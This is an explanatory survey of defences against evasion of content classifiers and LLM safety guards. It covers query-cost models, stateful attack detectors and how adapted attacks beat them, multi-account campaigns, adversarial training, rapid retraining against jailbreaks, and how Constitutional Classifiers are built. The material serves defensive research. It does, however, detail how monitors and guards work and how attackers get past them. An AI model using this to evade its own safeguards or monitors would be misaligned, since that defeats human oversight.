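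Transfer is a useful check because it needs no feedback from the target. For most files, the versions that Xu's search had made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, and PDFrate's operator could not have prevented this by changing or hiding the scores it reported.

A defence that changes the classifier's decisions can make attacks much less successful, even when the attacker sees only the chosen label. In label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, Yuan and colleagues succeeded 5.7% of the time within 5,000 queries against classifiers trained on altered images, compared with 81.0% against an ordinary classifier.

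### Services that publish scores and guards that only block

Yao provides the most direct comparison of different outputs, though on classifiers run locally for the experiment and not on a live service. The classifiers judged where an image came from: a camera or one of several AI generators. The attacker's aim was to have an image accepted as coming from somewhere else. The attacker trained a substitute on the classifier's answers, then followed the substitute's gradient. Yao varied only what the classifier returned:

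| Classifier | All scores | One score | Top label | Yes or no | Yes, no or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (weighted sum) | 100% | 91% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ready-made detector | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested | 9% |

Returning only a yes or no gave no protection, and the attacks' success didn't fall steadily as the classifier's answers became less informative. With all the scores, 95% of the substitute's errors were below about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.7 with yes-or-no answers. Attacks prepared on the substitutes built from yes-or-no answers still always worked. A substitute can be badly wrong about the score and still have a gradient that points in a useful direction.

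The attacker in this experiment had a big advantage because the part of the classifier that turns images into features was public. An operator who builds on a well-known public model gives attackers the same advantage, and hiding the score does little to reduce it.

Allowing "unsure" reduced attack success rates to between 0% and 9%, even though a third possible answer could give the attacker more information. Yao attributes the drop to the classifier accepting fewer images. This is in effect a stricter threshold, which also worked for the PDF detectors, but it leaves people with genuine but borderline images without a clear answer. Yao cautions that the low success rates show only that these attacks failed, since a different search might still find the images that the classifier accepts.

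A moderation service's main output is often a score. Perspective, which rates comments, lets each website choose its own threshold or have moderators read the worst comments first. Returning only a yes or no would force the same threshold on every website. But if customers can see the score, so can an attacker who signs up as one or uses a public demonstration page, as Hosseini and colleagues did. Even if a commenter sees only that a comment has disappeared from a website, they can still get its score from the service in these ways.

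The case for hiding scores is much stronger for a company that guards its own language model than for a moderation service, even if hiding them only makes an attack take more queries. The company sets the threshold itself and can record the scores for its engineers, while users see only that the guard has stopped an exchange. Those users lose little, though someone whose harmless request was blocked can't tell whether its score was close to the threshold.

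That gain has limits, since researchers reported in February 2026 that automated search can succeed against leading guards with only yes-or-no feedback. How much the extra queries protect a guard then depends on what the attacker spends or risks on each one, especially if blocked requests can lead to a suspended account. In every decision-based search that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries.

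## What does being flagged cost, and can a service detect the search?

Studies of evasion usually judge an attack by how many queries it needs. Debenedetti and colleagues think this count is misleading when the target is a classifier that detects forbidden content. Uploading a holiday photo to a social network carries almost no risk, but a user can lose their account over an upload that the classifier flags. A search that needs few queries may still be too risky to run if the classifier flags most of them.

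They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each, such as a fee or the time it takes. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flag. Whether a query counts as flagged depends only on the classifier's decision, even if that decision is wrong. A picture of a puppy counts as flagged if the classifier blocks it, and a forbidden picture that evades the classifier counts as unflagged.

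In their ImageNet tests from the previous section, the classifier flagged 244 of RayS's 328 queries and 1,789 of HopSkipJump's 3,591. (ImageNet has no forbidden content, so they treated each photo's correct class as forbidden.) If each query has a base cost of 0.01 and each flag adds 5, RayS costs 3.28 for its queries and 1,220 for its flags, or about 1,223 in all, and HopSkipJump costs about 8,981. Almost all of the cost comes from flags. HopSkipJump uses about 11 times as many queries as RayS but costs only about 7 times as much, because the classifier flagged a larger share of RayS's queries.

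RayS beats HopSkipJump whatever a flag costs, since it makes fewer queries of both kinds. The ranking can change when one search avoids flags by making more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned RayS to do this and ran both versions against a commercial detector of sexual images. For alterations of the same size, the original needed 225 queries with 172 flagged, and the redesigned version needed 311 with 79 flagged. With the base cost kept at 0.01, the totals are:

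| Cost of a flag | RayS, ImageNet | HopSkipJump, ImageNet | RayS, commercial detector | Redesigned RayS, commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.28 | 35.91 | 2.25 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 5.72 | 53.80 | 3.97 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 247 | 1,825 | 174 | 82 |
| 5 | 1,223 | 8,981 | 862 | 398 |

The original RayS is the better choice against the commercial detector if the attacker gives flags no weight. The redesigned version becomes the better choice at a weight per flag that is still less than that of an ordinary query.

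### The price of avoiding flags

In the existing searches that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, 50% to 84% of queries were flagged, and the Boundary Attack had the highest share. About half is expected for any search that works close to the threshold.

The redesigned searches cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. RayS, which limits the change to each pixel, needed only two to three times as many unflagged queries, while searches that limit the total change to the image needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries overall. On ImageNet, the redesigned HopSkipJump avoided roughly 340 of the original's 953 flags but made about 1.1 million more unflagged queries. That is about 3,300 extra queries for each flag avoided, so the redesign helps the attacker only if a flag is at least 3,300 times as bad as an ordinary query.

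Platforms reveal little about how they filter content, so Debenedetti and colleagues used published rules to guess how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an unflagged one. Facebook at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, yet it let users put 1,000 photos in one album. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day. They concluded that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. The redesigned HopSkipJump is well worth using at the top of that range but wasteful at the bottom.

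Unflagged queries can also use up accounts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, consider an attacker on X who makes 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account each time they reach the daily limit, the unflagged queries use up about 400.

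They therefore developed searches that can be tuned to any ratio between the two costs. The improvement reached 40% in some settings, but was small when a flagged query cost only two or five times as much as an unflagged one. Their searches also beat the earlier redesigns when unflagged queries were free, which is the case the redesigns were meant for. So the huge numbers of extra queries in the 2023 results came partly from inefficient searches, and a defender shouldn't assume that avoiding flags will always take that many.

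An operator can deter flagged queries by banning accounts and slow all queries with a rate limit. A service with strict bans and no rate limit encourages attackers to replace flagged queries with unflagged ones. Neither measure affects an attacker who searches on a substitute model.

### How many flags should an account survive?

An operator can't ban everyone whose query it flags, because some flags are mistakes. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless queries, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues measured on Claude's traffic. A user who sends 1,000 harmless queries then has a 39% chance of at least one flag. If the service acts only on the seventh flag, and mistakes are independent, that user's chance of punishment is about one in a million. An attacker who gets half their queries flagged while searching for a way past the guard reaches the seventh flag after about 14 queries.

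Such a limit separates the two groups well, but not perfectly. If flags never expire, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless queries has a 24% chance of being flagged at least seven times. Mistakes also aren't independent. Someone who studies toxicology may ask the same kind of question every day, and a guard that wrongly flags one such question will probably flag others.

A limit on flags also forces the attacker to use more accounts. If a platform had screened uploads with the commercial detector and banned each account after seven flags, the original RayS would have used up 25 accounts for a typical image, and the redesigned version 12. The detector itself sold its answers at a flat price and banned nobody. Whether 12 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on what the platform requires at registration, since an email address is much easier to get than a verified phone number or a payment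 card.

### Recognising a search from its queries

A search tries many slightly different versions of one input, so a service that stores recent queries can look for this pattern, even among queries that passed the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues compare this to a website that locks an account after several wrong passwords, regardless of how close the guesses were. Similarly, the service doesn't have to identify which query would have evaded its classifier.

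Researchers tested three simple detectors, each storing only the last 50 queries, on a network that classifies small photos. Without a detector, Square Attack fooled the network every time. The detectors caught it in 66 to 92 of 100 attempts, depending on the detector and on how the network had been trained, typically after 17 to 34 queries. The attacker was the only user in these tests, whereas a real service has to find the attacker's queries among everyone else's.

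Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, made an early proposal for doing this with a separate history for each account. A neural network E turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The service compares a new query x with the k most similar earlier queries from that account, x₁ to x_k, and computes the average distance

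D(x) = (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x_k)‖) / k

If D(x) falls below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can cancel the account, either immediately or after a random delay that makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query triggered detection. Chen and colleagues measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding.

If the service stores encodings instead of images, the detector can still recognize a slightly rotated copy as similar, the records take up less space, and the service doesn't have to keep its users' pictures. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, because an encoding that can match two similar images still contains information about them.

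Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the images in a standard training collection if they arrived in random order. But real users don't send random images. Someone who uploads ten photos of the same birthday cake looks more like an attacker than someone who uploads unrelated images, so the real rate of false alarms could be much higher.

Keeping a separate history for each account also lets an attacker avoid detection by spreading a search over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) points out that the 2019 detector also cleared its memory after each detection, so it caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack. The detector proposed in that paper, also called Blacklight, keeps compact fingerprints of all users' queries in one store and rejects any query too similar to an earlier one, whoever sent it. The store is finite, so the service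 has to empty it about once a day. According to Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Blacklight's designers calculated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset. Every standard search they tried against it failed.

### The defences that failed in 2023

Feng and colleagues then adapted six existing searches to four of these defences, three for image classifiers and one for a malware classifier. Against each defence, at least one search succeeded in 99% or more of the attempts. No attack on Blacklight had succeeded before the searches were adapted, and almost all did afterwards. The attacker lost between 2 and 21 accounts per image to the 2019 detector, which bans accounts.

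The weakness was that rejections showed the attacker roughly how similar queries had to be for the defence to reject them, much as a classifier's yes-or-no answers reveal where its threshold lies.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, so that it also rejected less similar queries, every search they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time, while false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On ten million harmless queries, that would mean 90,000 wrongful rejections instead of 20,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) formally analyzes this trade-off between detection and false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes the problem to comparing queries one pair at a time, since two harmless queries can easily resemble each other by chance and an attacker can keep each pair just different enough to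 avoid detection.

The defences made attacks somewhat more expensive. One search on small photos needed about 1,500 queries instead of 900. At the prices services then charged, Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost at between less than $1 and about $18 per image. They counted every query as costing the same, which is the practice Debenedetti and colleagues object to. Suspending accounts after a few rejections would cost attackers more, but with a false alarm rate of 0.2% the service would also suspend many innocent customers.

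### Adding the history of scores

Frames from a fixed security camera look almost identical, so a detector that relies on similarity alone will wrongly flag them as an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use the classifier's scores to tell the two apart. In a search, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift over time. The scores of camera frames should not drift this way. Their detector first collects at least 15 similar queries, then uses a standard statistical test to check whether successive scores are correlated. The operator can run this test even when users see only a yes or no.

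They tested it on 100 sequences of 50 queries from five different attacks, and on 300 harmless sequences. A third of the harmless ones consisted of unrelated photos, a third of noisy copies of one photo, and a third of camera frames:

| Detector | Attacks caught, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Attacks caught, ImageNet | False alarms, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 100 of 100 | 197 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 190 of 300 |
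| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 53 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 41 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |

Blacklight could avoid false alarms only by missing about half the attacks, whereas the new detector made no errors. The harmless sequences were deliberately difficult, so this test gives little evidence of how often Blacklight would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

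The first of two reasons for caution is the detector's speed. When Lee and colleagues hid attacks in a longer stream of queries, the detector took an average of 20 queries to spot one on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues' recent search, described in the previous section, fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier on 55% of photos within 50 queries. Lee and colleagues didn't test that search, but a detector that takes about 45 queries may often be too late to stop it.

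The other concerns the adapted attacks from 2023. Two of them failed on all 20 images from each collection, even though Lee and colleagues used only the similarity part of their detector and allowed 50,000 queries. But in their tests the same two attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The two groups used different networks and settings, but Lee and colleagues may also have run much weaker versions of the attacks, so their result is poor evidence that the new detector would withstand the originals.

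Storage was not a problem at this scale. For streams of about 30,000 queries, the fingerprints took up at most 7.5 megabytes and the scores at most 17.9 megabytes. Most of the score data came from ImageNet's many classes, so a content classifier with one score per input would need far less. A service with millions of users would have to store more data or delete it sooner. If it stored more, it would also have more to search before answering each query.

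### Attackers with many accounts

Stores shared by all users are meant to deal with attackers who have many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy its models by collecting their answers as training data. With seven flags allowed per account, that many accounts could receive about 168,000 flags. Copying a model differs from evading its guard, but the operator faces the similar problem of recognising that apparently unrelated accounts are working together.

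Khilar simulated copying campaigns with 50 accounts each, hidden in real chat traffic. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none of them. A monitor that looked for accounts moving together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts being monitored. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a low false alarm rate with useful detection. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would make up 0.05% of the total.

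The underlying difficulty is that ordinary users also act in groups. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company may test a model from ten accounts at once. Suppose that a harmless group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and that the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. No monitor that sees only the queries can then catch the campaign in more than

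α / π

of weeks. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the operator accepts a false alarm in one week out of a hundred, the monitor can catch at most 10% of campaigns. Other evidence can help a lot. When Khilar revealed 30% of a campaign's accounts, as payment or network records might, the monitor could identify 96% to 100% of them all, though this test assumed that the size of the campaign was known.

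Searches for evading inputs should be easier to link than copying campaigns, because the queries in a search resemble one another more closely. With text, though, a detector has to recognise similar meanings in different words. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language models that does this across accounts. It groups conversations by content as they arrive. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a second language model checks whether the most suspicious parts belong to one attack.

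The monitor was mainly meant to catch hacking tasks that an attacker had split into innocent-looking parts and spread over several accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. About 99% of the traffic had almost no added delay. But the 1.47% refusal rate is far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for most of their classifiers.

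The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, although it wasn't designed to. Six testers attacked it for two months, and those who tried jailbreaks tended to reuse variants of the same one, even after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that such monitoring helps but doesn't solve the problem. The monitoring also intrudes on privacy more than a store of image fingerprints does, because a model reads parts of several customers' conversations side by side.

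*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging similar queries as a group cut the success rates of two automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but that attacks adapted to this defence still succeeded up to 100% of the time. Adapted attacks had also beaten the image defences three years earlier. Eykholt and colleagues would still recommend monitoring, because a detector that only slows an attacker down gives the operator time to tighten its limits or block the accounts involved.

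## Does training on evasive examples make a classifier harder to evade?

Attacks on a classifier produce inputs that the classifier misjudges. An operator can label those inputs correctly and train the classifier on them, which usually makes the same attack less successful. Whether this training helps against other attacks depends largely on where the examples come from.

In the simplest version, the operator adds past evasions to the training data and retrains the classifier. Take the invented spam filter from earlier, which gives "winner" a weight of 3, "free" 2 and "meeting" −4, with a threshold of 4. Spammers get past it by adding "meeting". Suppose that retraining on their messages raises the weight of "meeting" to 0. A message with all three words now scores 5 instead of 1, and the filter blocks it. But if "agenda" has a weight of −3, a spammer can add that word instead and score 2.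 Retraining has also removed a real sign of legitimate mail, so the filter now blocks an honest email inviting the winner of a raffle to a meeting with free lunch.

The more demanding version searches for new evasions during training. It attacks the current classifier, trains it on the results and attacks again, so it would find "agenda" once "meeting" stopped working. Researchers often call both versions adversarial training, although they can give very different results.

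### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the second version as a single problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y its correct label and θ the classifier's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier is. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Computing the inner maximum means finding the allowed change δ that makes the classifier most wrong, which is an attack. E averages the result over the training data, and the outer minimum means adjusting the weights to make that average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

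If the loss stays small even for the worst change in the allowed set S, no change in S can fool the classifier. In practice, training can only approximate the worst change, which it does by following the gradient for several steps. To test this approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran this gradient search from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The search therefore probably finds changes that are nearly the worst, though rare worse ones may exist.

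Training on examples found by a weak search gives poor results. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large alterations made in a single step, the networks learned to resist those alterations but not ones found by a search with more steps. The network also has to be big enough. Some very small networks trained against the multi-step search gave every image the same label.

Their larger network for handwritten digits classified 98.8% of images correctly without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. That is a big improvement on ordinary networks, which such attacks can fool on almost every image. But a normally trained network got 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos right, so the adversarially trained one made more than twice as many errors on them.

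### Results on malware detectors

Anderson and colleagues tried a simple form of this training on their Windows detector. They added 1,543 evasive versions of ransomware files, which their agent had found during its own training, to the detector's 100,000 training files. They then retrained the detector and attacked it with the same agent. The evasion rate on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about eight files at most. The agent had trained only against the old detector, so an attacker who adapted to the new one might have evaded it more often.

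They also noticed that their editing software left unusual traces in the files. Every file they had altered was malicious, so the detector could have learned to recognise the software instead of the malware. An attacker using different software would leave no such traces, while a harmless program edited with the same software might set off a false alarm.

Malware researchers soon took up the worst-case version of this training. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied Mądry's formula and noted that earlier studies had only retrained on evasive examples. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested twelve attacks and four defences, and found that adversarial training was the only defence borrowed from image classification that worked well.

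The most detailed test comes from Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. They trained MalConv, a classifier that reads a program's raw bytes, against three attacks that keep the program working. One moves code within the file, one rewrites instructions and one adds bytes that never run. Making one evasive file could take from 30 seconds to a few hours. Even with weakened attacks and over 140 parallel processes, one pass through the training data took one to ten days.

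They then ran full-strength white-box attacks on the retrained detectors, using 100 malicious files that were not in the training data. The table gives the attacks' success rates:

| Attack in the test | Original detector | Trained on random changes of the same kind | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 78% | 5% | 14% |
| Rewriting instructions | 26% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
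| Adding bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% | 21% |

Training a detector on randomly altered files barely helped. The alterations have to exploit the detector's weaknesses, but they needn't be the strongest possible. Training against a single round of code-moving, the least demanding option, cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 30%, even though the attacks in the test ran for up to 200 rounds.

The original detector caught 96.1% of unaltered malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Training on moved code or rewritten instructions lowered this to about 95%, and training on all three attacks lowered it to 91.2%, which raised the share of unaltered malware missed from 3.9% to 8.8%. The detector trained on all three would miss about 22% of malware with moved code, compared with 90% for the original, by the formula in the section on malware. It would miss less malware overall than the original if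 more than about one malicious file in 15 used moved code.

Training on evasive examples can also make a detector easier to evade. When Lucas and colleagues included files with more added bytes in training, the detector caught only 17% of unaltered malware, and the byte-adding attack's success rose to 94%. The detector had become so bad at telling malware from harmless files that it needed a very high threshold to keep false positives at 0.1%, and the attacker only had to get a file's score below it.

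*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes a later method that saves computation by altering bytes without keeping the program working, since a training example, unlike an attacker's file, doesn't have to run. The resulting detectors were on average 54% more robust and 7% more accurate on ordinary files than earlier ones, with 91% less computation.

### Changes that training left out

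Mądry's formula calculates the loss only for changes in S, the set of changes allowed in training, so training doesn't penalise a classifier for misjudging other changes. The digit network remained accurate against pixel shifts as large as those it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the shifts were slightly larger. In the terms Ilyas and colleagues used, the training discourages reliance on features that a change in S can reverse, but not on other fragile features.

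Some protection carries over between changes that have similar effects. In the best case, training MalConv to withstand moved code also halved the success rate of attacks that rewrite instructions, from 26% to 13%. Training on rewritten instructions did little against moved code. When Lucas and colleagues tested the detector trained on all three attacks against a toolkit of other changes, it caught 49% of the files, compared with 23% for the original detector.

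Text classifiers show a similar pattern. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, retrained a BERT-based spam filter on two kinds of altered message and tested it on seven others. On the five that resembled a kind it had trained on, it came within 2.3 percentage points of a filter trained on every kind. The other two exploited how computers encode and display characters. On one of these, the retrained filter caught 79.7% of the spam, up from 41.3% before retraining but well below the 99.5% caught by the filter trained on every kind.

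The fully trained filter's ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. The filter therefore blocks nearly three times as many legitimate messages, although Salman and colleagues call the increase marginal.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a bigger gap in models that score texts, for example to rank search results. Training these models on word swaps made them harder to fool that way but didn't reliably help against inserted content. In models that reorder search results, stronger training was sometimes associated with less resistance to inserted content.

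Researchers can define exactly which pixel changes an attacker may make to an image, but nobody can list every way to phrase a forbidden request. One remedy is to have people look for attacks that automated methods miss, though people will miss some too. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) did this with an early guard that filtered a language model's stories for passages in which someone gets hurt. People attacked the guard by hand and with software tools, and the researchers retrained it on the attacks they found. Retraining did not worsen its performance on ordinary stories.

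### Retraining after each new attack

A defender who can update a guard quickly may not need to anticipate every attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies. They gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and had it write imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the guard on the imitations and harmless conversations.

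After retraining, attack success fell more than 240-fold on new attempts with the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on variants that the guard had not seen. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy. The researchers set the threshold to keep the refusal rate the same, so the guard hadn't improved simply by blocking more. Filters that matched fixed text patterns also did well on the original strategies but much worse on the variants.

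Peng and colleagues made the variants themselves to stand in for attackers who adapt. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the updates worked might find ways around them.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guard in commercial use at the Chinese security company Sangfor. When staff confirm a new threat, language models generate about 4,000 training examples and the system retrains the guard. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's manual process. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language that the models generating the examples handled poorly.

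The table follows six of these threats. Three disguise familiar harmful requests, and three involve harmful content that the guard had not learned to recognise. The scores run from 0 to 100 and fall both when the guard misses harmful inputs and when it blocks harmless ones:

| Threat | Round of training | Original guard | Just before its round | Just after its round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
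| Disguise | 1 | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Misinformation about territory | 2 | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 3 | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 4 | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Disguise | 5 | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Disguise | 6 | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

The guard kept what it had learned because each round retrained it on all the earlier data too. Its scores on five of six general benchmarks rose over the six rounds, and the sixth hardly changed. But earlier rounds raised its score by at most 11 points on threats it had not yet trained on. This probably understates how much carries over, because a round begins only when a threat gets past the current guard, so the table omits threats that earlier training had already stopped.

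Ming and colleagues also addressed the problem that Anderson's group had noticed. They put harmless requests into the same disguises so that the guard could not learn to block every disguised request. The original guard blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the round-five disguise, and the retrained guard blocked 1.7%.

Fast retraining helps only after an attack has been detected. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that treats unusual prompts as possible new jailbreaks and learns from them, typically reaching its best performance after two updates. In Ming and colleagues' tests, the guard never adapted to the two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts looked ordinary. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automatically collects newly published jailbreaks, for example every week or month, but it can't collect attacks that their inventors keep secret.

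A gap stays open even after staff know about it. Sangfor's 14 successful rounds took 16 to 24 hours each, or 224 to 336 hours in total. If the rounds didn't overlap, the guard had a known gap for 15% to 23% of the two months. Each threat had also been getting through before anyone confirmed it.

It is also unclear whether repeated updates would eventually block every evasion. *FORK* (2026) updated an attacker and a guard in turn, four times each. The guard improved a lot at first, but the average rate of attack success within five attempts then levelled off at 33% to 38%. Each later attacker update raised that rate by 2 to 5 percentage points against the guard it faced. These figures come from the same 65 cases used for training, so they don't measure how the guard would do on new ones.

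Peng and colleagues think rapid updating works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious harm, or tries a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones, because the defender then has time to respond. They consider rapid updating inadequate on its own when a single answer could do great harm.

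## How are the classifiers that guard language models built?

An operator pays to run a guard on every exchange, though almost every exchange is harmless. A guard as capable as the model it protects could nearly double the cost of the service, so designers try to cut computation without losing accuracy. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful example because the company has published several versions and compared their costs.

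### From written rules to training data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues began the first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that set out which content the guard should block and which it should allow. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas. The rules about harmless content help stop the classifier from blocking a whole subject. A guard against chemical weapons, for instance, has rules that permit school chemistry and questions about common medicines.

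A language model then writes the training data. The researchers used one trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers also had these texts translated, paraphrased, or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. An automated attacker added new jailbreaks, which is a form of the training on evasive examples described in the previous section. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless requests.

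Because the data come from the rules, staff can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real ones to label. But invented conversations may not resemble what users type. Cunningham and colleagues, who built the 2026 version, suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

The first prototype was impractical. Its classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version added 0.38 percentage points to refusals and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

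That version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers used the same methods with the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the guard refused about 1.74% of traffic. A guard's refusal rate therefore depends partly on how much its rules cover, so comparing two guards by this rate alone can be misleading.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The 2025 guard's prompt classifier could read the whole prompt before deciding, but its answer classifier had to produce a score after every token (a word or part of a word).

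The training labels apply to complete answers, with y = 1 for a harmful answer and y = 0 for a harmless one. Let p_t be the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

λ × L_text + ℓ(y, p₁) + ℓ(y, p₂) + … + ℓ(y, p_T)

The penalty ℓ(y, p) is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_text is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token. It keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets its weight.

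A guard that has stopped an answer can't undo the decision if later text turns out to be harmless, so the highest score so far is what matters in use. Training on that highest score gave better results, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token then affects the weight updates. Sharma and colleagues therefore started by training on each token's score separately and moved gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

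Later testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Some prompts and some answers look harmless unless the two are read together. The researchers had trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to elicit answers that look harmless on their own, but it missed some of these attempts.

### Reading both sides together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then rescores the conversation every few tokens as the answer appears. Reprocessing the whole conversation each time would be very slow, so the classifier stores its earlier calculations and processes only the new tokens.

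Classifying whole exchanges didn't require a special training method, because the ordinary prompt classifier also worked well on them. People hired to attack the system found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as with the separate classifiers. But the guard cost 50% more to run, because a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku now processed the answers instead of a smaller one.

### Saving the larger classifier for suspicious traffic

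A cascade reduces compute by putting a classifier that uses little of it in front of one that uses more. The first classifier checks every exchange and escalates any that look suspicious to the second, which determines whether the system refuses. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute and may cause a short delay, but it doesn't cause a refusal. The operator can therefore set the first threshold low enough to escalate many harmless exchanges.

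Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), give the cost of such a system as

C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. Harmful traffic is rare enough to ignore in this calculation. In the 2026 cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it.

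The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of this saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which by itself needed only a third of the exchange classifier's compute. The cascade cut the remaining compute by a factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 expected from these rounded figures.

Cascades also carry a risk, because the second classifier never checks what the first one lets through. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches only 93%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that a slightly weaker first stage could give an attacker a significant advantage, even if the system did just as well on a fixed set of examples. For the 2026 cascade, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

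### Classifiers that read the model's activations

The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the obvious next step was to reduce it. At each layer, a language model already represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of processing the text again.

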